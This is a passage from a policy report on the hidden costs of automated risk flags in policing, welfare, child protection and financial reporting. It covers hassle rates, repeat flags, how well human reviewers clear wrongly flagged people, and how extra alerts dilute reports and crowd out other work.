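Targeting total underreporting would find more unpaid tax, but it wouldn't make the audit rates equal. If the IRS used predictions to choose whom to audit, it would audit non-Black claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants. It would also need more skilled staff, since auditing a return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claims. Elzayn and colleagues found that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants until it had more examiners.

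### The hassle rate

The law professor Jane Bambauer argues that American courts pay too much attention to precision when they judge police searches. Bambauer (2015), in *Hassle*, proposes that they also consider the hassle rate, which is the chance that the police will stop or search an innocent person:

hassle rate = innocent people searched / all innocent people in the population

The hassle rate is the false positive rate with searches in place of flags. Her main example is an imaginary study showing that 60% of Harvard's dorm rooms contain illegal drugs. If the police search all 6,000 students' rooms, their precision is 60%, which is high for a police search, but they also search all 2,400 innocent students, a hassle rate of 100%. *The Definition of Suspicion in an Era of Modern Policing* (Slobogin, 2016) describes a variant in which the police pick ten rooms at random. Precision is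 still 60%, but they would search only about four innocent students, a hassle rate of 0.2%.

Bambauer argues that courts could ignore hassle while police work was slow, because officers couldn't search many people. Software removes that limit. A program that is right 90% of the time could still cause hundreds of thousands of pointless investigations if it looked for something as common as music piracy.

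Police stops in New York show how much the scale of a programme can change. In 1997 and 1998, a special police unit stopped 45,000 people, and 21% of the stops led to an arrest. In 2010 and 2011, the police made almost 1.3 million stops under a programme in which 6% of stops led to an arrest. The share of stops leading to an arrest fell by about 70%, while the number of stops per resident rose more than twentyfold.

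A citywide hassle rate can hide large differences between groups. Bambauer cites a study of Los Angeles in which police made 4,500 stops per 10,000 Black residents and 1,750 per 10,000 white residents. These figures overstate the hassle rates because they include guilty people. But searches of minority residents found illegal items less often, so higher offending rates probably don't explain the whole difference.

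Her remedy is to choose at random among equally suspicious people, which keeps hassle low and gives officers less opportunity to act on prejudice, but the police catch fewer offenders. In the ten-room search, they would find drugs in about six rooms and leave thousands of others unsearched.

### When the same people are flagged again

The simple hassle rate counts each person once, however often the police stop them. Bambauer suggests giving extra weight to repeated stops, because studies have found that frustration and distrust grow faster than the number of stops. Suppose each wrong flag does twice as much harm to the same person as the one before. In the example of the five agencies, the same 10,000 wrong flags would then cause about six times as much harm if the agencies shared a model as they would if the agencies' errors were unrelated. The doubling is invented, but any weight that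 rises with each flag makes the shared model look worse.

A single agency can flag the same person repeatedly. Rotterdam used a model to rank its 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. The model's 315 inputs included gender and language skills, which change slowly or not at all, so someone with a high score one year was likely to have a high score the next. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city investigated repeatedly. She had done nothing wrong, and she said the investigations had harmed her physical and mental health.

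Pooling data can spread one error to many decisions. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records from many public authorities to look for welfare fraud, and *Data Justice Stories* (2022) reports that officials used it mainly in low-income neighbourhoods. A mistake in one authority's records could therefore lead another authority to suspect someone, while people in richer areas whose records had similar mistakes were less likely to be checked. A court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that the system violated the right to private life.

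Past flags can also influence future ones. If an agency investigates one group more often, it finds more errors in that group, and a model trained on the results flags the group even more. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (2025) warns that such feedback loops can amplify even small biases. Investigating a small random sample helps to break the loop because it shows how common real cases are among people the model would not have flagged.

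A single agency can block repeat flags on people it has already cleared, as HMRC plans to do with its travel data. Doing this across agencies is harder because they would have to share data about those people, which could create a new source of suspicion.

There is little evidence on how common repeated flags are. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent studies of public-sector AI in use are still rare.

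### What equal treatment can cost

Equalising wrong flags can let more real cases through, which is the main objection to it. Amsterdam would have had to ignore 41% of flags on non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random, to bring their false positive rate down to the Dutch level. For every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, this would have spared 73 innocent people and missed 145 more real cases. Raising the threshold for non-Dutch applicants would probably miss fewer real cases, because it removes the weakest flags first. But the city would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their nationality, which many people would call discrimination.

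An organisation can sometimes treat groups more fairly without detecting less. In the tax study, the IRS could have audited Black claimants less often and found more unpaid tax, because its existing target was a poor guide to who owed the most. An organisation should therefore check whether it is looking for the right thing before it accepts weaker detection for the sake of fairness.

Equalising can also move the burden to groups nobody was checking. Reweighting Smart Check by nationality widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, and the city hadn't looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Four yes-or-no characteristics make 16 subgroups, which would have left an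 average of only 100 pilot applicants in each.

A city could equalise the rates by wrongly flagging more Dutch applicants, which would help nobody. Reporting the number of people wrongly flagged in each group alongside the ratios would reveal this. Even if the numbers are equal, one group may be harmed more, since a late payment is worse for someone without savings. Reviewers can also narrow or widen the gap between groups before a flag does any damage, and trials in child protection have tested this effect.

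## Testing whether human review clears the wrongly flagged

How well human review protects innocent people depends on how many wrong flags the reviewers dismiss. In the example of the 100,000 people, the system flags 400 real cases and 1,990 innocent people. If reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and dismiss 85% of the wrong ones, they confirm 360 correct flags and about 300 wrong ones. About 45% of the flags they confirm would therefore be wrong.

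### Why reviewers confirm wrong flags

Seeing a flag can change how a reviewer reads a file. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely on the machine too much. They also describe the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes ignore it even when it is right. A reviewer who ignores flags will clear innocent people but also dismiss real cases.

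In *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, Charette gives an example of staff deferring to software. The US Veterans Administration used software that rated veterans' disabilities significantly more generously than human raters would have, and staff overrode only 2% of 1.4 million ratings. The veterans gained from that mistake, but staff who defer this much would presumably also let through mistakes that hurt people.

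A reviewer who is not swayed by the flag may still have no other evidence to check it against. If a false record caused the flag and the reviewer consults only that record, they will repeat the error.

Reviewers may also be short of time. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) describe a child-protection agency in the western US where teams meet for an hour to discuss up to four reports of suspected abuse or neglect. That leaves about 15 minutes for each family. On busy days, a supervisor decides alone on any report the team doesn't reach.

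The same study points out that the two mistakes have very different consequences for the agency. If staff dismiss a report and the child dies, the agency can expect bad publicity and political pressure. A needless investigation is burdensome and often stigmatising for the family, but few people outside the family hear about it. This difference gives reviewers a good reason to confirm a doubtful flag.

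Some reviewers lack the power to dismiss a flag. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports that British council officers who handle benefit claims could raise a claimant's risk score but not lower one that looked wrong. Other reviewers can overrule the algorithm but often don't. Gilman quotes an investigation of welfare algorithms in India that wrongly recorded poor people as car owners and living people as dead. The investigation found that officials often sided with the algorithm even when people proved they were entitled to benefits.

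### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence on how reviewers treat wrong flags comes from a study of an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Call screeners there decide which reports of suspected child neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records about the family. At the time of the study, a score of 18 or more for the risk that a child would be removed from home made an investigation "mandatory", though screeners could decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

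Some of the early scores were wrong, partly because database queries returned zeros for families who did have a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores the model should have given. Screeners sent investigators in 66% of the cases marked mandatory, but in only 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. They rejected the other 43% even though each rejection needed approval, which suggests they noticed something wrong in some of these cases.

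Screeners were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, which are the ones that produce wrong flags. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When the displayed score was too high, they clearly corrected for it only in the highest band. Overall, the results support keeping people in the process, as the study says, but they are weaker evidence that human review clears the wrongly flagged.

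For comparison with the 57%, screeners investigated about 45% of all cases in the study. Most of the miscalculations were small, so many of the families with mistaken flags would have had fairly high scores anyway. A caller's report can also justify an investigation whatever the score. The study counts a score as wrong only if the model should have produced a different one, so a correctly calculated 19 for a harmless family doesn't count as an error.

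De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well because they could still look at the original records, had learned the job before the software arrived, and were free to disagree with it. The researchers couldn't test which of these mattered most. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports in a 2024 summary of the research that some screeners felt pressure to follow the scores, or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree. A rule that requires approval to dismiss a flag but not to confirm one will tend to discourage disagreement in the same way.

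*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers a longer period and reports how often referrals led to an investigation that substantiated no allegation. After the county introduced the score, this rate fell by about 18% for both white and Black children, from 21.7% to 17.8% of referrals involving white children and from 24.8% to 20.2% of those involving Black children. Other changes in the county could have contributed, but the rate rose for abuse reports, which the score could not affect because the county must investigate all of them.

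The results were less clear for the highest-risk families, for whom the software selects an investigation by default. Unsubstantiated investigations became rarer in this group, but investigations that did not lead to foster care became more common. That increase may not be bad, because an investigation can help a family even when the child stays at home.

### Trials that showed or withheld the score

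Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and a computer chose at random whether they could see a risk score for each household. The score summarised the family's history but did not include the new allegation, which the team read separately. The teams did not have to follow the score or look at it.

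Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The figure in an earlier draft was 29%. If the scores had no effect, a difference of at least 21% would occur about 7% of the time, so this result alone is not conclusive. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also improved, and that improvement is somewhat less likely to be due to chance.

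Teams that saw a score seem to have chosen better which families to investigate, though they did not investigate more families or simply choose those with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. Teams that saw a score also mentioned family structure and recent changes more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams time looking up the family's history and left more time for the current allegation.

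In the trial, teams with scores also investigated low-risk Black children at about the same rate as other low-risk children, while teams without scores investigated them much more often. This is encouraging, but the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

If the team dismisses a report about a family that should never have been under suspicion, the family often never learns of it. If it doesn't, an investigator visits the home. But the trial tested the effect of adding a score to human judgement, not whether people correct a score. The law did not allow a group in which the software decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimated how such a group would have performed and found no sign that it would have done better than the teams with scores.

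A second randomised trial covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, gave supervisors a risk score alongside the usual case records. Children with the highest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements, while little changed for the others. The researchers found no evidence of wider racial gaps. Later reports of maltreatment fell, which suggests that the extra help went to families who needed it but doesn't show how many wrongly flagged families the supervisors cleared.

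The effects of showing teams a score may not last. In the agency that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families, but the effect was modest and shrank over time. The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because the morning and afternoon teams handled somewhat different cases.

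Results are also mixed across more places. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, studied more than a million investigations in 121 US counties that adopted risk scores for use during investigations rather than when a call came in. After adoption, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children but more often among poor children and those with high risk scores. Repeat confirmations did not fall, and the effects varied between counties.

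In many of these counties, a high score triggered an in-depth review by the caseworker and a separate one by a supervisor. The extra confirmations could mean that closer review found maltreatment investigators would otherwise have missed, or that the flag made investigators more inclined to see it. Eiermann's data can't distinguish the two, because the people who decided whether maltreatment had occurred knew about the flag. The Colorado and Allegheny studies are more informative because Grimon and Mills used hospital records and Allegheny's investigators never see the score.

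### Michigan's computer and its investigators

Michigan's MiDAS system decided some cases of suspected unemployment fraud alone and referred others to an investigator. The state later re-examined both kinds, apart from those that people had already appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

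| Who made the fraud finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

The better-known error rate of 93%, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. Even the lower figures need careful interpretation, because in most of the reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to, and the fraud finding was wrong only because they hadn't intended to cheat.

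The two groups of cases probably differed from the start, because the computer decided those where the claimant had failed to answer an online questionnaire or had answered yes to one of its questions. The table therefore doesn't establish that human involvement halved the error rate. It also includes only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so if investigators dismissed thousands of other suspicions, they did more good than it suggests. Still, at least 9,900 of the findings that the agency later withdrew were made after a member of staff had handled the case.

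Bad evidence explains many of these errors. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency averaged them over every week. Suppose a woman has no job for the first six weeks of a quarter, claims benefits, and then earns $1,000 a week for the remaining seven. Her employer reports $7,000, which the agency averages to $538 a week over the 13 weeks. She appears to have been working during the six weeks when she truthfully reported no earnings. An investigator who looks at the same average will see the same apparent fraud.

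*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the first 6,872 reversals among cases that staff had handled. Averaged wages led to 72% of these reversals, or about a third of all the staff-handled cases the agency had re-examined by then. Another 15% occurred because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. Some of the people whose wages it had averaged may have committed fraud, because the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers didn't. But an investigator could have asked for those figures before accusing anyone.

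The agency had also made careful review difficult. According to Gilman, it laid off a third of its staff when it introduced MiDAS, including nearly the entire fraud investigation unit. Annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million, so the agency made money from findings its remaining staff might have questioned.

A 2017 settlement required human review of each fraud allegation, and the state legislature passed a similar rule. Both were better than letting the computer decide, but the 44% figure shows that such a rule guarantees little if reviewers rely on the computer's evidence.

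### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities used a risk model to pick out childcare benefit applications that might be inaccurate or fraudulent. An official had to review each flagged application by hand. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the official received no information about why the model had given the application a high risk score, and that the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often.

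The authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents and demanded large repayments. Parents had to prove their innocence without knowing what they had supposedly done wrong or which documents were missing. A parliamentary inquiry criticised officials for assuming from the start that 80% of recipients were fraudsters, and the government resigned in January 2021.

Amnesty treats the missing explanation as a central failure, and for the parents it clearly was. But it can't fully explain why the reviews failed, because the social workers in Allegheny and Colorado didn't get explanations for their scores either. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing screeners the model's inputs might have discouraged them from checking the original records.

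The social workers also had a caller's specific allegation to judge, such as a toddler left alone overnight, and could ask whether it was plausible and met the legal standard. The Dutch officials had only a general suspicion about an application. It is hard to know when one has disproved such a suspicion, especially in an office that expects most applicants to be cheating.

### What reviewers need

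The clearest difference between the better and worse reviews is whether reviewers had information the flagging system had not used. Allegheny's screeners could see family records that the faulty queries had missed. In Michigan, many fraud findings relied on the same averaged wages even after staff had handled them. Colorado's designers left the current allegation out of the model, partly for practical reasons and partly to remind social workers that their own knowledge mattered. Adding every available fact to a model may make its flags more accurate but leave the reviewer with less to check them against.

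The other main difference is whether reviewers can dismiss a flag on their own authority. Teams in Colorado could ignore the score without approval, while Allegheny's screeners needed approval to dismiss the highest scores and still rejected about a third of them. An organisation that wants supervisors to approve dismissals could also require approval for confirmations, at least for those that stop someone's income. It should also tell reviewers when an appeal overturns one of their confirmations, because otherwise the only mistakes they hear about will be real cases they wrongly dismissed.

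No study has varied these conditions one at a time, and child-protection workers differ from benefit clerks in training and in many other ways. A review with both features may therefore not work, but an organisation can test it on its own cases.

### A test with unlabelled cases

The basic idea is to put some unflagged cases into the review queue without telling the reviewers which they are. An auditor could run the test as follows:

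1. Draw a random sample of cases that the system did not flag, and add them to the queue.
2. Remove the scores and reasons from every case, and give all of them the same neutral instruction, such as "check whether this claim is correct".
3. Let reviewers decide each case as usual, but intercept the unflagged ones before anyone contacts the person or stops a payment.
4. Ask someone who doesn't know which cases the system flagged to re-examine a sample from both groups, using fresh evidence.
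5. Compare how often the reviewers confirmed flagged and unflagged cases, and how often they were right.

Suppose the auditor adds 200 unflagged cases from a population in which 0.5% are real. About one of the 200 should be real, so if the reviewers confirm 30, about 29 of those decisions are wrong. That means the reviewers are finding fault with roughly 15% of the innocent people they review, though with a sample of this size the true rate could be about 10% to 20%. If the reviewers confirm unflagged cases as often as flagged ones, either the flags are useless or the reviewers can't tell real cases from innocent ones.

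The 15% is probably too low for innocent people whom the system flags, because their records tend to look odder than average. Drawing the unflagged cases from just below the threshold makes the comparison fairer. But more of those cases will involve real wrongdoing, so the re-examination in step 4 becomes essential.

This test hides the flag from everyone, so it can't show whether seeing the flag sways reviewers. To measure that, the auditor can show the flag on a random half of the flagged cases. If reviewers confirm 40% of the cases with a visible flag and 30% of the others, showing the flag accounts for the ten-point difference. Detecting a gap of that size reliably takes about 350 cases in each half. The auditor should then check whether the extra confirmations were correct, since a flag may also help reviewers notice a real problem.

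The DWP already has much of what it needs for the first test, because its staff receive a mix of high-risk and control cases without seeing the scores. Other organisations may find it harder to hide which cases were flagged. If a flag normally arrives with a reason, such as "abroad for 12 weeks", reviewers will quickly spot the cases without one.

The test also puts innocent people under scrutiny they would otherwise have escaped, so it should use as few as possible and stop at a check of the paperwork. Where a proper review requires a phone call or a home visit, the auditor can use closed cases instead, with the names and dates changed. Some of these cases should involve people the system flagged who later proved their innocence. If reviewers see only what was on file at the time, the share of these people they clear directly measures how well the review protects the wrongly flagged. The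 auditor should also include cases in which the flag proved correct, because a reviewer who clears everyone would otherwise get a perfect score.

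## Measuring what extra flags take from other work

Reviewers can clear innocent people only if they have time to look at each case properly, and every extra flag takes up some of that time. Suppose an investigator gets ten flags a week, five of them real cases. Her agency then lowers the threshold for flagging, and she gets 50 flags a week, six of them real. If all 50 look alike, she can't tell which ten would have reached her before, so even those ten now each look only 12% likely to be real, down from 50%.

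If she reads all 50, she finds every real case, including one she would have missed. But the 40 extra reviews take time from her other work, such as interviewing witnesses. The crowding cost is the value of the work she leaves undone.

Her agency can undo most of the dilution by putting the highest-scoring flags at the top of her queue, even without showing her the scores. Crowding is harder to fix, because she must either spend the time to read all the flags or leave some unread.

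### How banks come to report too much

US banks have to tell the government about transfers that look like money laundering. They send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which forwards them to investigators. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts built a model of this system to show how more reports can carry less information. It has five steps:

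1. A customer makes a transfer, which has a small chance of being money laundering.
2. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer. If it does, it gets a signal, high or low, that is usually right but never certain.
3. The bank decides whether to report the transfer. A report costs staff time and can't convey everything the bank knows.
4. The agency sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
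5. If the agency proves laundering and the bank had not reported the transfer, the government fines the bank. It never fines a bank for a needless report.

In Takáts's model, the cost of an investigation rises with the square of the effort, so each further increase in the chance of finding the truth costs more than the last. The agency therefore does best to set its effort in proportion to the probability that a transfer is laundering. Takáts sets no fixed limit on the number of cases the agency can handle.

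Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The bank then gets a high signal for 90 laundered transfers and 90 legal ones. Suppose also that a report with a 50% chance of being right justifies enough effort to give the agency an 80% chance of finding the truth. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from Takáts's formulas.

| | Bank reports only high signals | Bank reports everything |
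|---|---|---|
| Reports | 180 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that are laundering | 50% | 10% |
| Agency's chance of finding the truth about a reported transfer | 80% | 16% |
| Laundering cases prosecuted | 72 | 16 |

When the bank reports everything, the agency prosecutes 16 cases, the same number as it would with no reports. The reports are useless, even though the bank still has its signals.

High fines push the bank to report transfers it thinks are innocent. A transfer with a low signal has a 1.2% chance of being laundering, and if the bank doesn't report it, the agency has about a 2% chance of finding out the truth. The bank's risk of a fine for staying silent is therefore about 1 in 4,200. If a report costs $100, reporting saves the bank money on average once the fine exceeds about $420,000.

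Fines that are too low also fail, because the bank has no reason to monitor. As fines increase from zero, prosecutions first rise and then fall back to where they started. Takáts concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the agency will already be investigating harder, which makes a fine more likely for any bank that does not report.

His other remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report, because every report makes the others less informative and the bank doesn't bear that loss. In the example, raising the cost of a report to $200 would double the fine the government could impose before the bank started to report everything. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole and still keep the incentive.

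US figures fit the model. Fines rose steeply from the mid-1990s. The number of reports banks filed grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", meaning banks reporting transactions whether or not they are suspicious. One bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader. But the fall in prosecutions could have other causes, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities, and Takáts had only a few years of national totals.

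The model also depends on the agency being unable to tell a strong report from a weak one. Real reports describe the transaction, and in some countries the bank adds a risk rating, so an agency can sort them. Dilution should be weaker there if the ratings are honest.

### Two tests in Italy

Italian banks rate the risk of each suspicious transaction report from 1 to 5, and the country's financial intelligence unit then rates it too. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used these ratings to test whether pressure on banks leads to worse reports. They compared 325 banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with 411 that they didn't. The authorities hadn't chosen the banks at random, so the researchers gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones.

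Inspections led banks to file about 18% more reports. Reports that the unit rated high-risk and those it rated low-risk rose by similar amounts, and the share rated high-risk did not change significantly. Nearly all of the increase came from banks that the authorities disciplined after the inspection, even if only with a letter of reprimand.

This is good evidence that moderate pressure doesn't have to lower the quality of reports. It doesn't refute Takáts, whose model also predicts better results when fines rise from a low level. All four researchers worked for the authorities that carried out the inspections, so some caution is warranted. Even if the quality of reports stays the same, an 18% increase in their number gives the unit 18% more to read.

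After an inspection, the share of reports that banks rated as high-risk rose by about seven percentage points, but the unit's own ratings showed no clear increase. Gara and colleagues suggest that banks either sincerely believed they were finding riskier transactions or wanted to look as if they were. Either way, a high rating becomes less useful for sorting reports when banks give it to more of them.

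dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the preceding years. In 2009 Italy replaced fixed reporting rules with a system that relied on banks' own judgement, partly to reduce needless reports. The study concludes that banks responded by reporting on weaker evidence. But it infers the banks' standard of evidence from the number of reports relative to the number of crimes, so a rise in reports counts as a lower standard almost by definition.

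Its figures on what the intelligence unit did with the reports are more useful:

| Year | Share of banks' reports not analysed | Share of analysed reports dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| 2009 | 12.4% | 20.7% |
| 2010 | 27.9% | 13.1% |
| 2011 | 37.4% | 4.0% |
| 2012 | 7.5% | 5.4% |

Dismissals nearly tripled in 2009, as one would expect if banks were raising false alarms, but by 2011 they were below their starting level. According to dalla Pellegrina and colleagues, the later improvement came from a new computer system and an increase in staff from 97 to 121. Those changes may well explain why the backlog shrank in 2012, but they explain less well why the dismissal rate was low in 2011, when the backlog was at its worst. The unit may have analysed the most promising reports first and left the weak ones in the queue.

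The backlog is clearer evidence of crowding than the dismissals are of dilution. At its peak, more than a third of reports were waiting, and the unit said delays often made it hard to intercept suspicious money in time. The two studies are also easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because the inspections took place mostly after the unit had caught up.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

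ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and lampposts to detect gunfire. Software classifies each sound and locates its source, a company employee checks it, and the police send officers to the scene. Chicago introduced the system in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018.

Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, studied how ShotSpotter affected the police response to 911 calls unrelated to gunfire. Because districts got the system at different times and some never got it, they could compare changes in response times between districts with and without it. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected the whole city, such as a bad winter or the pandemic. After a district got ShotSpotter, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to these calls, officers took 13% longer to arrive, and the probability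 of an arrest fell by 9%.

In an earlier draft, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) report that the most urgent callers waited an average of about five minutes for a dispatch and 13 minutes for an officer to arrive. The delays therefore amount to a little over one minute for dispatch and a little under two for arrival. About 3% of calls led to an arrest, so a 9% fall means roughly one fewer arrest per 370 calls.

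The draft also has evidence that the alerts caused the delays by keeping officers busy. The city had about 70 alerts a day, which took up some 75 hours of officers' time. Delays were larger on days with fewer officers on duty, and arrival times hardly changed during the morning and early afternoon shift, when there were few alerts. In districts that already had the system, each extra alert in a day added about six seconds to the average dispatch time and eight seconds to the average arrival time.

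This last comparison is weaker than the others, because a day with more gunfire is probably busier in other ways. Chicago was opening police technology centres and introducing body cameras in the same period, though the results held when the researchers allowed for both. The dispatch figures are more reliable than the arrival figures, because about 45% of arrival times were missing. Some recorded arrival times are also wrong. The criminologist Eric Piza told South Side Weekly that officers in other cities often mark themselves as on the scene before they get there, so they can concentrate on a possible gunman.

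A correct alert takes officers away from other calls just as a false one does, though it may achieve something in return. Residents report only about 12% of gunfire, according to research cited in the draft, so the system could in principle lead police to many shootings they would not otherwise hear about. But the researchers found no lasting change in gun arrests, solved gun crimes or the number of victims.

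The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* is more favorable to the technology and rejects many common complaints about it, but still advises police departments to check whether they have the resources to respond to the extra alerts. This fits the Chicago results, where delays were about half as large on well-staffed days.

### What happened when Chicago switched it off

Chicago's shutdown of ShotSpotter in September 2024 provided a second test. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compared response times for the most urgent calls before and after. In the police beats (small patrol areas) that had had sensors, the average response was 4.2 minutes faster after the shutdown, about twice the improvement in other beats. This suggests that removing ShotSpotter shortened responses by roughly two minutes.

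SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, disputes this in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. It objects that the "before" months ran from March to August and the "after" months from October to March, so the analysis compares summer with winter. Its monthly breakdown shows that beats with sensors were 1.3 to 1.8 minutes slower than the others from April to June, but about equal to them in July and August, before the shutdown. They did not become more than two minutes faster until December.

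The company has an interest in the answer, but its point about timing is good. Officers stop responding to alerts on the day the alerts stop, so most of the improvement should have appeared in October. The objection about seasons is weaker. Comparing the two groups of beats already removes any seasonal change that affects both equally, so the objection holds only if summer slows the police more in the beats that had sensors. That is plausible if shootings there rise more in summer, but a single year of data can't establish it. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would help to settle the question.

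For now, the removal adds little to the evidence from the rollout. The rollout study covers seven years and compares districts on the same dates, so a difference between one summer and one winter can't explain its results.

### Reports of child abuse material

When US online platforms become aware of child sexual abuse material, they must report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline. NCMEC tries to work out where the people involved are, then forwards the report to the police.

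*How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (Stanford Internet Observatory, 2024) is based on interviews with 66 people from technology companies, police forces and charities. Many of them called the system enormously valuable because it leads to the rescue of children. But the police had more reports than they could handle and struggled to choose between them. An officer might have two reports, each about a person who uploaded one illegal image. Investigating one would uncover nothing further, while investigating the other would reveal that the uploader is abusing a child, and the officer can't tell from the reports which to investigate first.

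This closely matches the dilution Takáts described, since platforms often know more than they report. Some leave fields in the reporting form empty because managers won't assign engineers to automate filling them in. NCMEC hesitates to publish guidance on what to include because a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that it acts as part of the government. If it told platforms what to look for, courts might treat their searches as warrantless government searches and exclude the evidence.

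Reports also take longer to process if no platform employee has looked at the file. Platforms find many images by computing a hash, a short code that identifies a file, and comparing it with the hashes of known abuse images. Because a match is strong evidence, a platform may report it automatically if it has too few reviewers or wants to spare them from seeing the image.

The legal problem comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If an employee has already viewed the file, the police can open it without a warrant, because they are only repeating a private search. If nobody has viewed it, opening it may count as a new search. One federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that police need a warrant in that case, though courts disagree about whether a hash match is enough to let them open the file without one.

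If no one at the platform has viewed a reported file, the police may need a warrant to find out what it shows. NCMEC can't open the file either, so it can't screen it first. Sometimes the file turns out to be an image that thousands of people have shared out of outrage or as a bad joke. The image is still illegal, and the platform was right to report it, but the report gives the police little to act on. The reporting form has a box for marking such images, but platforms don't always tick it. The delay can also ruin good cases. At the time of the Stanford study, platforms had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and had often deleted it by the time the police asked for more.

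A platform that doesn't view the file saves its staff time and distress, but the police may lose much more time as a result. The company doesn't bear that loss, just as a bank in Takáts's model doesn't bear the loss when it makes other banks' reports less informative.

### Meta's reports and its reply

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sends NCMEC more reports than any comparable company. It made over 2.6 million in the last three months of 2025 from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. NCMEC criticised the quality of these reports in March 2026. In a reply to Senator Chuck Grassley that May, Meta (2026) disputed NCMEC's account but acknowledged several of the problems:

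- In mid-2025 Meta extended its automatic scanning of Instagram, which produced a wave of duplicate and near-duplicate reports.
- Some reports contained gore that had nothing to do with children, because of a fault in how Meta bundled files together.
- A classifier estimated that some users who said they were adults were really children. The reports didn't explain why, so police had too little to persuade a judge to let them request records.

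Meta says it has fixed the first two faults. For the third, it now explains the classifier, includes at least 30 messages of conversation in text-based reports, and labels cases where the classifier is the only evidence that the user is a child. These changes are sensible, and the label should reduce dilution because police can see which reports rest on weaker evidence.

Meta also blames NCMEC for part of the burden. In September 2025 the two organisations created a category for reports of sexual messages to children with no aggravating factors, so that NCMEC could forward these as information instead of as cases to investigate. According to Meta, NCMEC kept sending them to the police task forces as ordinary cases until early 2026 because of a coding error. Meta says fixing the error led to a drop of about 45% in the reports reaching the task forces, excluding those about abuse images.

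This is Meta's account of a dispute in which it has a lot at stake, and Meta doesn't say what share of its reports police could use. But if the 45% figure is right, much of the burden came from a routing mistake that NCMEC could fix without Meta changing its detection. An organisation with too many flags should check for duplicates and misdirected reports before raising its threshold, because removing them loses no real cases.

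### Estimating crowding cost from response times

To estimate crowding cost, an organisation first has to find out what its reviewers or responders would otherwise be doing. It can then proceed as follows:

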